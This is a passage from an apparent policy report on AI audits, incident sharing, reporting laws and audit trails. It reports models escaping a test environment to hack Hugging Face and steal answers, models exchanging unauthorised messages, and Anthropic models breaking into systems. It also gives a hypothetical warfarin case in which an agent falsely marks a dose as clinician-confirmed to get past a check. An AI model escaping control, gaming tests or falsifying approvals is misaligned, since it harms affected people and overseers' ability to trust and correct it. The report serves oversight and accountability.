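Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight because it relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication and redact anything, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The review is AAL-1 at most on the assurance scale because, although METR saw non-public information and checked a real claim, nearly all its evidence came from a document that Anthropic had written.

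METR also assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a month-long pilot, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, and METR could read their raw chains of thought, the working notes models write before answering. The pilot examined risks from the companies' own use of AI agents, which pre-release testing tends to miss. It therefore went further than a model evaluation, but METR had only one month for four companies and must have relied heavily on what they told it, so AAL-1 seems right here too.

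### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies then signed agreements, but the terms differ.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that METR had started work. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions within certain categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in them. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, but they have less access and more limited rights to publish.

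The first results appeared three weeks later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held about 15 interviews. METR also examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

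In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research. METR, an outsider with access to Anthropic's data, made this assessment public. None of the earlier model tests could have produced a finding like that.

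OpenAI announced its arrangements a month after Anthropic, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four groups, each with a limited assignment. Apollo Research will test four claims:

- OpenAI's training didn't reward models for subverting human control.
- Strong tests and red teaming don't bring out such behaviour.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

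These are very close to the verifiable claims that Brundage and colleagues had called for in 2020.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. It can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that this looked a lot like contract work. Mowshowitz also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

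The table leaves out Goodfire, whose work is useful but isn't really an audit. The table's levels are estimates based on the published terms, not ratings by AVERI.

| Evaluator and lab | Extent | Access | Limits on publication | Approximate level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | 11 weeks for the first assessment | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment staff | Redactions in set categories; no veto | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 |
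| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Redactions of confidential information; limits on using what employees say | AAL-1, perhaps slightly higher |
| METR at OpenAI | One training run in the first phase | Versions of the model from during training, records of its behaviour | Redactions and possible delays | AAL-1 |
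| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Redactions; nothing on internal-only models | AAL-1 |

METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2 because METR's staff could see a lot of internal data and question the people who produced it. It falls short because the first assessment covered one subject, whereas AAL-2 calls for a broad look at risks across the company. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI lasts longer and covers several stages of a model's life, but OpenAI selects much of the material. If METR keeps its access and also examines security and decision-making at Anthropic, a future assessment could reach AAL-2.

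### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Altman had spoken of "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce, OpenAI's partner in the pilot, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable to" an employee's. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides whether to grant requests for more access.

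Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot because OpenAI did it voluntarily and the evaluators were credible, but argued that it didn't meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. It plausibly did fulfil that weaker promise. OpenAI has not yet kept the larger one, but may only be late, since it and Transluce intend to follow the six-week pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027.

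Transluce negotiated some useful protections. It will report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's findings without redactions.

### What labs may redact

A lab and its auditor can both behave well and still leave the public with little evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its assessment in November. Anthropic said the information could help competitors speed up their development. The concern is plausible, and many safety advocates share it because faster competitors would make the race more dangerous. But readers have only METR's conclusions and a list of what it could and couldn't discuss.

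Anthropic held much stronger powers over the October review, including a veto, yet redacted nothing, probably because METR had seen so much less. As evaluators get deeper access, their public reports will probably contain more gaps, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of how open a lab is. Better measures are whether the lab can suppress a conclusion and whether the evaluator may say that a redaction mattered. METR could say so at Anthropic, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

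Two restrictions in OpenAI's terms are harder to defend. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. The public knows least about these models. Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This rule protects OpenAI from having one person's mistake published as fact, but an employee with a serious warning may see little point in telling Apollo.

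Labs have some reason to worry about leaks, because any auditor that holds several labs' secrets will be an attractive target. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information.

### Money and independence

Donors currently pay for much of this work. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment apart from free use of AI models, and Transluce accepts only computing power, equipment and desk space from OpenAI. In August, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The 2020 report had suggested that companies or taxpayers might pay, but the labs have so far not had to settle that question because donors have provided the money.

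An auditor funded by donors rather than by a lab's fees can criticise the lab without risking its income. However, donors may lose interest, and they seem unlikely to fund thorough annual audits of every large developer. In accounting, the audited company pays, which gives the auditor a reason to keep its client happy. Brundage and colleagues wanted auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and they called for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. OpenAI's new protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, though such rules can be hard to enforce in a small field where people often change jobs.

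Besides money, social ties can threaten an auditor's independence. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not, because it was too close to Anthropic, had too few staff and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thought that a financial auditor with such ties would have to withdraw.

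METR's published findings partly answer the objection that it isn't independent of Anthropic. METR wrote that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked and that Anthropic might have crossed its own warning threshold, which an evaluator under Anthropic's control would be unlikely to publish. The objection that METR lacks authority is much stronger. Anthropic has compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but unlike a bank, Anthropic can end its examiners' access whenever it likes, and it would be most tempted to do so when METR had found something serious.

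Cotra (2026) raised a more fundamental doubt in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that talk of auditing is premature because labs don't make standard safety claims that someone could clearly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. An accountant can check a company's books against well-known rules, but METR often has to use its own judgement, which the public can't check if the evidence is secret. Apollo's four claims at OpenAI are an attempt to supply such standard claims, but a claim such as "strong tests don't bring out subversion" still depends on how strong the tests are.

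Even an evaluator who reaches no firm conclusion can have an effect. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' behaviour and found three cases in which they had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that, while assembling records to share with METR, the company noticed some that the search had missed. These led it to a fourth case before METR had found anything.

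### A legal duty in Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to pass a law requiring large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Once the requirement in the law, SB 315, takes effect in 2028, those developers will no longer be able to give up audits because they dislike an auditor's findings.

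The law is closer to the first form on the 2020 list than anything the labs have done voluntarily, because a government requires the audits. Its effect will depend on who counts as independent and how much auditors get to see. Brundage and colleagues warned that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and proposed an accreditation scheme and a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that supervises accounting firms in the United States. If developers can choose a lenient firm and show it only a few documents, the public might learn less from annual audits than from METR's voluntary reviews. There are also few qualified auditors, and the first audits are only about a year away.

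### Verdict on the task force

There is no sign that OpenAI, Google or Intel had helped to create a task force on auditing by the end of 2025, so the 2020 recommendation counts as **not carried out**. This verdict is less certain than most. The recommendation was addressed to a coalition, so no single lab was responsible for it, and a small working group might have attracted little attention.

The labs' record would look better if the report had asked them to give outsiders access. OpenAI had given evaluators early access to models since GPT-4, and in 2026 it went considerably further. Google joined METR's pilot that year. But each lab negotiated its own terms with each evaluator, and questions the task force was supposed to study, such as who should pay and how to protect trade secrets, were still open when labs and evaluators had to address them in the agreements of late 2026. Anthropic,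 which was not a coauthor, has set a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence, according to EconoTimes. The proposal would come from one company rather than a coalition, but it would cover much of what the task force was meant to research.

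## Sharing of AI incidents

Brundage and colleagues recommended in 2020 that developers share more information about their own systems' failures, "including through collaborative channels". Auditors can't ask about incidents they don't know about. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic discovered one of the break-ins by its models only while preparing records for METR, and the public knows about it because Anthropic chose to publish it.

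### What counts as an incident

The 2020 report's definition of an incident covers behaviour that could cause harm as well as behaviour that does. It would include a chatbot recommending a dangerous dose of a drug, even if the user ignored the advice.

A software vulnerability is a weakness that can exist in a program for years before anyone exploits it, whereas an incident is an event. Misuse by a customer differs from both because the system may be working as its developer intended, as when a model accurately translates a fraudster's emails.

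The differences between vulnerabilities, misuse and incidents affect how willing companies are to report them, though a real case can involve more than one. Computer security has long-established ways of reporting vulnerabilities, and a lab that reports a customer's misuse can usually add that it caught the culprit. Reporting an incident, however, means admitting that the lab's own product went wrong.

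### Why developers keep quiet

A developer that discloses an incident suffers the consequences alone, mainly bad publicity, while all its competitors can learn from the mistake. Brundage and colleagues thought this gave developers a reason to report mostly good news, which left regulators and users with a skewed picture of the risks. A lab that publishes its incidents will probably also look worse than a lab that had more but published none.

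They wanted to make disclosure cheaper, and listed what it would take for developers to share information that wasn't already public:

1. Processes that protect companies from undue damage to their reputations, for example by making reports anonymous.
2. A trusted, neutral third party that signs a non-disclosure agreement with each company, then collects its private information and anonymises it.
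3. An organisation to run an online database, with a way to submit new incidents and strong protection for private ones.
4. Money and publicity, so that people contribute to the database and use it.
5. Researchers who look for patterns in the incidents.

Brundage and colleagues wanted the sharing of AI incidents to become routine, but acknowledged that no database of published incidents can show whether a company has admitted all the problems it found.

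### The AI Incident Database

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit consortium of businesses and other institutions, was already building an AI incident database when the 2020 report appeared. Volunteers and contractors had filled the pilot version with cases they found in public sources. The finished database, inspired by aviation's incident databases, opened to the public in November 2020, according to the Responsible AI Collaborative (2022), which now runs it.

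By May 2023, editors of the AI Incident Database had indexed 500 incidents from more than 2,500 reports, according to *Editor's Story* by Atherton, Lam and colleagues (2023). VCU's *The AI Incident Database* (2025) put the total at more than 1,200 in November 2025, including data leaks, collisions involving cars on autopilot, and investment scams that used faked videos.

The Partnership on AI told the US government's standards institute that both individuals and organisations could submit reports to the database, so developers are free to contribute. But the database was designed to rely on press coverage. When the database launched, *Cataloging AI Gone Wrong* explained that users submitted descriptions based on media reports and editors decided which to accept. There is no sign that OpenAI, Google or Intel regularly submit their own incidents.

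The AI Incident Database is the public platform that Brundage and colleagues wanted, and it has people to maintain it, but it lacks a steady supply of private information from companies. It is therefore a good record of failures that journalists have noticed, but a poor guide to those that only a developer could know about. Aviation has confidential schemes through which pilots report their own mistakes, including ones that nobody else saw.

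### What labs disclose themselves

Labs that describe their incidents usually do so on their own websites. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. It withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong. In the longer one, OpenAI admitted that the model's behaviour had seemed slightly off to some expert testers, but that it had released the update because its other tests and a trial with users looked good.

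That admission is useful because other developers can learn from the mistake of trusting favourable numbers over testers' doubts. However, OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent when users were posting the flattering replies online.

Its competitors have published similar accounts, also after users had complained about the problems. In February 2024 Google explained why its Gemini app had produced historically inaccurate pictures of people, and in September 2025 Anthropic explained how three technical bugs had made Claude's answers worse.

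The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is a harder test of openness, because outsiders could see the damage but not who caused it. During an internal test of hacking skills, OpenAI's models escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the test's answers. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but didn't yet know which model was responsible (Willison 2026, *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

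OpenAI's first notice (2026) was fairly detailed for something written so quickly, but it left out a lot. The company filled some of the gaps in updates a week later and others in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which it published on 26 August with a full technical report.

| What an outsider might ask | First notice, 21 July | Later disclosures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which models did it? | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both with reduced safeguards | The unreleased model, a research prototype, was mainly responsible |
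| How did they reach the internet? | Through an unknown flaw in another company's software, which OpenAI didn't name | The software was Artifactory |
| Did they break into anything else? | Parts of OpenAI's own research systems; no other outside victims named | Accounts on several other services, and another company's application |
| When did it start? | No dates | The models first left each other unauthorised messages in May |
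| Were there earlier warnings? | None mentioned | An OpenAI team had noticed some of this behaviour in late May |
| Why did nobody act on them? | Not discussed | The leaders handling a related security incident in July didn't know about the messages or grasp their significance; OpenAI was still reviewing why |

The most important omission from OpenAI's first notice, in July, was the timing. The notice correctly said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. According to the August account, however, the alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement and about seven weeks after an OpenAI team had seen the first signs. The July notice made clear that the models were dangerous, but it didn't reveal that OpenAI had missed a chance to stop them.

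AI executives outside OpenAI wanted more information, including how the model had rationalised its actions, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release details of the attack for the industry to study (ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*). OpenAI had promised a technical report and delivered it about five weeks after the first notice. It also let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate the models' behaviour and publish their own findings, so readers don't have to rely entirely on OpenAI's account.

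OpenAI named itself within a day of making the connection and later disclosed facts that embarrassed it, though we can't know whether it would have been as open if Hugging Face had not already published. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. This fits the 2020 report's account of incentives, since admitting a failure is less damaging when a competitor has just admitted a worse one.

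By the end of 2025, OpenAI had **partly carried out** the recommendation to share more information about AI incidents. It had shared more than it did in 2020, which meets the literal wording, but mostly when a problem was already public, and there is little evidence that it used collaborative channels. Companies may exchange information privately through industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, but outsiders can't assess those exchanges. The Hugging Face reports are a considerable improvement, but one well-documented incident isn't enough to show that OpenAI shares such information routinely.

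The verdict for Google is also **carried out in part**, though the evidence is thinner. The verdict for Intel is **not carried out**, though a chip maker has fewer AI incidents of this kind to report. Anthropic's record by the end of 2025 was similar to OpenAI's. In 2026 Anthropic went further in one respect, by searching its old records for break-ins and publishing what it found.

### Malicious users

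Labs disclose more about their customers' misconduct. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all publish reports on people who have used their models for fraud, hacking or propaganda. OpenAI's report of October 2026, for example, covered Russian and Iranian influence campaigns that used ChatGPT.

These reports can help social media companies, journalists and other labs recognise the same groups elsewhere. Publishing them also poses less risk to a lab's reputation than describing its own failures, because other people are at fault and the lab appears vigilant. Readers can't learn from them how many campaigns the lab missed. Since most of the reports describe people abusing a model that works normally, they count only partly towards the 2020 recommendation on incidents.

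They relate more closely to the 2018 report's request to contact the relevant parties about a foreseeable harm. That request concerned how people might use a piece of research and wasn't addressed to companies, so it isn't a basis for judging any lab. But a company that can read a customer's messages may be able to foresee harm much more precisely than a researcher about to publish a paper.

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it believed worked for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. It said it had banned the hackers' accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

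In June 2025 OpenAI's safety team flagged a user's conversations about gun violence, but the company did not alert the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, shot two relatives at home and then killed an educational assistant and five pupils at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The province sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in September.

According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, the lawsuit alleges that members of OpenAI's safety team recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. The province also wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it handles conversations that could lead to violence. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share the attacker's chat history with the government (Weichel, *OpenAI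 refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026).

The claim that leaders overruled the safety team comes from whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, and no court has tested it. If it is true, the people best placed to judge the danger foresaw it, and OpenAI failed to do what the 2018 authors had in mind. Otherwise, the case is harder to judge, because many people write about guns and killing without planning to hurt anyone, and reporting them all would swamp the police and expose many innocent users to investigation. Anthropic faced an easier decision because the hackers in its case were already committing crimes against identifiable victims.

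The chat history would show how explicit the warning signs were. While OpenAI withholds it, outsiders have to rely on the two sides' descriptions, the problem incident sharing was meant to solve. There are legitimate reasons not to hand over private conversations, particularly to an opponent in a lawsuit. But OpenAI could describe its threshold for calling the police, and how this case compared with it, without publishing the conversations.

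### From choice to legal duty

Since January 2026, developers of the largest models have had to report some incidents to the state of California. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its full text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

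1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

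A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few specified things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, uses the same four categories and nearly the same definitions. For incidents, the main difference is how quickly developers must report them.

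| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after establishing that it happened, or having good reason to believe so |
| If the incident puts lives at imminent risk | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | The same |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
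| Public access to individual reports | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law |
| Anonymised summary for lawmakers | Yearly from 2027 | Yearly from 2028 |

New York can also fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

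Both laws create something like the neutral third party that Brundage and colleagues proposed in 2020. A state office collects confidential reports, removes the companies' names and summarises what it has learned. Unlike in that proposal, developers must take part, so a candid company is at less of a disadvantage. But they have to report far less than Brundage and colleagues hoped they would share. Three of the four incident categories require actual harm, so most near misses don't count.

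In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into another company, but California said that this didn't meet the threshold for reporting, as Pho (2026) wrote in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far less than $1 billion. The fourth category comes closest to covering the incident, since the models did get round OpenAI's controls, but it also requires deception and a materially greater catastrophic risk.

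New York's shorter deadline would probably have made no difference, because its categories are the same. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly two days after its security alert, faster than either law would have required. The definitions seem a more serious weakness than the deadlines, because neither the flattering version of GPT-4o nor a customer's discussion of a shooting with a chatbot fits any of the laws' four categories.

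A month after the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major lab to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and wanted the law to cover conduct that could defeat another company's security and expose its confidential information. That would include the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the unauthorised messages of May, which stayed on OpenAI's own systems. Those messages would have been the most useful thing for other labs to hear about at the time.

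OpenAI's request would obviously benefit the company, which had already accepted the drawbacks of disclosure and would now see its competitors bound by the same rule. Binding competitors is still a good reason to support the change, because that is how a legal duty solves the problem that Brundage and colleagues described. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also concluded that California would need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They expected the state's early decisions, including how it sorts the reports it receives, to shape its management of AI risks for years.

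In 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the state laws, a company has to decide whether an event fits one of four narrow categories before reporting it. By demanding documents, the commission may learn about events that a company decided not to report, though the public may see little of this information unless the commission brings a case.

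## Audit trails and other technical mechanisms

Incident reports and demands for documents only help if a company's systems recorded what happened. In 2020 Brundage and colleagues wrote that AI systems lacked traceable logs, which made it hard to hold developers to their claims about how a system was built or behaved. They left audit trail requirements mainly to standards bodies, but their recommendations on interpretability, privacy and secure hardware assigned more of the work to AI companies.

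### What a log must record

An ordinary server log records that a program ran and whether it crashed. That isn't enough for an AI agent, which can run without crashing and still do something harmful.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to copy patients' medicines from discharge letters into its prescribing system. A doctor gives it a letter from another hospital. That afternoon the patient receives ten times the correct dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and later bleeds internally. A good log would show that the error was more complicated than the model misreading the letter, which is what the doctor assumes happened.

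| Time | Log entry | What an investigator learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 09:02:11 | The doctor's identity and request; the model's version, standing instructions and permissions | Who asked for what, and which system responded |
| 09:02:14 | The scanned letter, and the text a scanning tool extracted from it: "warfarin 25 mg" | The letter says 2.5 mg, so the tool lost the decimal point |
| 09:02:20 | The agent's order for 25 mg; the prescribing system's refusal to accept it until a clinician confirms the dose | The safety check worked |
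| 09:02:23 | A second order for 25 mg, with the "confirmed by clinician" box ticked | The agent got past the check |
| 14:10:00 | A nurse's record of giving the dose | The last person who could have caught the error didn't |

The scanning tool produced the wrong number, and the agent falsely stated that a clinician had approved it. The false statement is the more serious fault because the agent could do the same with any drug, however well the scanner works. If the hospital had logged only the final order, the investigator would probably have blamed the model for the scanning tool's error and missed the false statement.

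The best evidence against the agent is that the log contains no message to the doctor, and no reply, between the two orders. Their absence proves something only if the system logs every message and nobody has deleted any, so an investigator has to know how complete the log is and who could have changed it.

The log also has to contain the model's output, because running the agent again on the same letter might give a different result. Language models usually generate text partly at random, and the developer may have updated the model since. If the model writes working notes before it acts, those are worth keeping too, though they may be incomplete or wrong about what led to the action.

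Even a perfect record of that morning wouldn't show why the hospital or the developer had thought the agent safe to use. Brundage and colleagues therefore wanted audit trails that could begin when developers first define the problem and continue through training and testing to the analysis of accidents. In established safety engineering, a developer links each safety requirement to the part of the design that meets it and the test that checks it. Here the investigator would look for a requirement that the agent never confirm a dose on a clinician's behalf, and then for the corresponding test. Who is to blame depends on whether somebody ignored a failed test or nobody wrote one.

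Recording everything forever has drawbacks. The log in this example contains a patient's medical letter, and a hospital that keeps millions of such logs gives thieves more to steal. Brundage and colleagues listed efficiency, completeness and protection against tampering among the things designers must weigh. They noted that AI developers could already produce many records, such as code changes, logs of training runs and all of a model's outputs. But AI had no equivalent of IEC 61508, a safety standard used in nuclear power and many other industries, to settle which records a developer must have.

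### DeepMind's Verifiable Data Audit

Whoever keeps a log can usually edit it. In March 2017 DeepMind announced a way round this problem. *Trust, confidence and Verifiable Data Audit* (Suleyman and Laurie, 2017) described a ledger of everything DeepMind's health division did with hospital patients' data. Brundage and colleagues (2020) cited this approach as something that could give people confidence in records of data use. Mustafa Suleyman was a DeepMind cofounder. Ben Laurie, who was DeepMind's head of security and privacy according to Quartz, later became one of the 2020 report's Google coauthors.

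DeepMind had reason to want more trust. Its Streams app, which alerted clinicians to acute kidney injury, needed access to hospital records. In July 2017 the UK's data protection regulator ruled that the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had broken the law by giving DeepMind patients' details to test the app (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018).

The ledger was meant to work like this:

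1. Each time DeepMind's software used a piece of patient data, the system would add an entry recording which data it had used and why, for example to check a blood test against the National Health Service's algorithm for kidney injury.
2. The system would calculate a "hash" of the entry, a short code that comes out differently if anyone changes the entry. It would combine these hashes in a branching structure called a Merkle tree, in which each hash summarises the ones below it and a single hash at the top summarises the whole ledger.
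3. A hospital or another trusted body could keep the top hash and check later versions of the ledger against it. If DeepMind had quietly altered an old entry, the check would fail.
4. Hospital staff could search the ledger in real time, and might set alarms for unusual uses of data.

Each level of a Merkle tree has half as many hashes as the one below, so proving that an entry belongs to a ledger of a million entries takes only about 20 hashes. Blockchains, such as the one behind Bitcoin, also stop people from rewriting old entries, but most rely on many strangers' computers doing large amounts of computation to agree on the record. Suleyman and Laurie thought the health service could do without this because it already had institutions that people trusted to verify a ledger.

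They acknowledged a weakness in the design. Hashes can show that nobody has altered an entry, but not that the software made an entry every time it should have. To rule out these "blind spots", DeepMind would have needed mathematical proofs about its software as well as expert audits of its code and data centres. Hashes also can't show that the stated reason for using the data was true.

Hospitals were to be the first to use the ledger, but in the Royal Free case the regulator had found fault with the hospital itself. Suleyman and Laurie suggested that hospitals might eventually let patients or patient groups check the ledger too. It would have recorded the use of data, not the behaviour of an AI system. In the warfarin example, it would have shown that the agent opened the letter but not that it ticked the box.

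### Was it delivered?

DeepMind probably never finished Verifiable Data Audit. In its response to the review panel's first report in summer 2017, it promised to launch "the first steps" later that year (DeepMind Health, 2017). These would log every access to stored patient data by people or machines, reduce the need to check code by hand, and give hospitals reports on access.

Verifiable Data Audit was still unfinished in 2018, when King (2018) wrote in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* that the company was "continuing to build" it. According to Royal Free London, it was announced that November that Streams and its team would move to Google Health. In April 2020 Brundage and colleagues still called Verifiable Data Audit a "proposed" project. Laurie may not have checked that word in a paper with so many contributors, but he was well placed to correct it. In 2021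 Google decided to close Streams, the product the ledger was meant to cover, as MobiHealthNews reported in *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams*.

DeepMind may have put some early parts of the ledger into use without announcing them. Streams did have ordinary audit logs. DeepMind told its reviewers that the app recorded every action and that the company could supply the logs in a legal dispute. But a hospital that received such a log would have had to trust DeepMind that it was complete and unaltered, which was the problem the ledger was supposed to solve.

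The design studio IF worked on how the ledger might look to patients and auditors. IF's *DeepMind Health* describes mock-ups with fictional data, and research that found that seeing the whole log at once would overwhelm people. IF chose to show a little and let patients ask for more. The prototype that DeepMind took into production was instead a device that let clinicians log in securely with their identity cards.

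The basic technology was probably not the obstacle. *Improving the auditability of access to data requests* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2018) presented a comparable system, already implemented twice, that lets people check who has accessed their data and helps auditors detect policy violations. Proving that a log has no gaps across a whole data centre is much harder, and DeepMind had also set itself that task.

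*Trillian*, the open-source software that DeepMind planned to use for the ledger, was more successful than the ledger itself. Google's engineers had launched it in 2016, and transparency.dev's *Tile-Based Transparency Logs* lists its later uses, including public records of the certificates that identify websites. Its developers now only maintain it and direct new users to a successor, Tessera.

In its 2018 report, the review panel urged DeepMind Health to find ways to make its public commitments reliable even if its leaders changed or its owners decided otherwise. Five months later, news came that Google would take over Streams. DeepMind itself had promised Verifiable Data Audit, so the project's disappearance is a more direct failure than ignoring a recommendation would have been, though DeepMind had warned from the start that it would be very hard.

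### Logging standards and the EU AI Act

Standards bodies were slow to take up the 2020 recommendation. The two standards that match it most closely, both on AI logging, were unfinished at the end of 2025.

| | ISO/IEC 24970 | prEN 18229-1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publisher | The international standards bodies ISO and IEC | CEN and CENELEC, their European counterparts |
| Purpose | Common requirements for logging events in AI systems | Logging requirements that fit the EU AI Act |
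| Stage in June 2026 | Final draft | Draft open for comment |
| Forecast publication in Europe | June 2027 | May 2027 |

Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard covers the technical side, and the European one builds on it and connects it to the law. Once the EU has formally listed a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The EU listed a quality management standard in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, but the logging standards are not yet at that stage.

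The AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in medical devices, to be able to record events automatically. As passed in 2024, it also requires providers and the organisations using these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that summer to delay them. The amendment came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into other products.

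Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that one reason for the delay was to give companies time to get the necessary standards and guidelines. The slow work on standards therefore helped postpone the legal duty as well.

The European draft, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, would resolve many of the questions in the warfarin case. It requires an AI system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can spot dangerous situations, notice substantial changes to the system and monitor it in use. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that doesn't happen, which would cover the missing message to the doctor. How much a provider must log depends on what could go wrong. If the harm would be irreversible, the provider must keep the logs long enough for people to identify the harm and its cause. That rule is much better than a fixed number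 of days for a drug that may cause bleeding weeks later.

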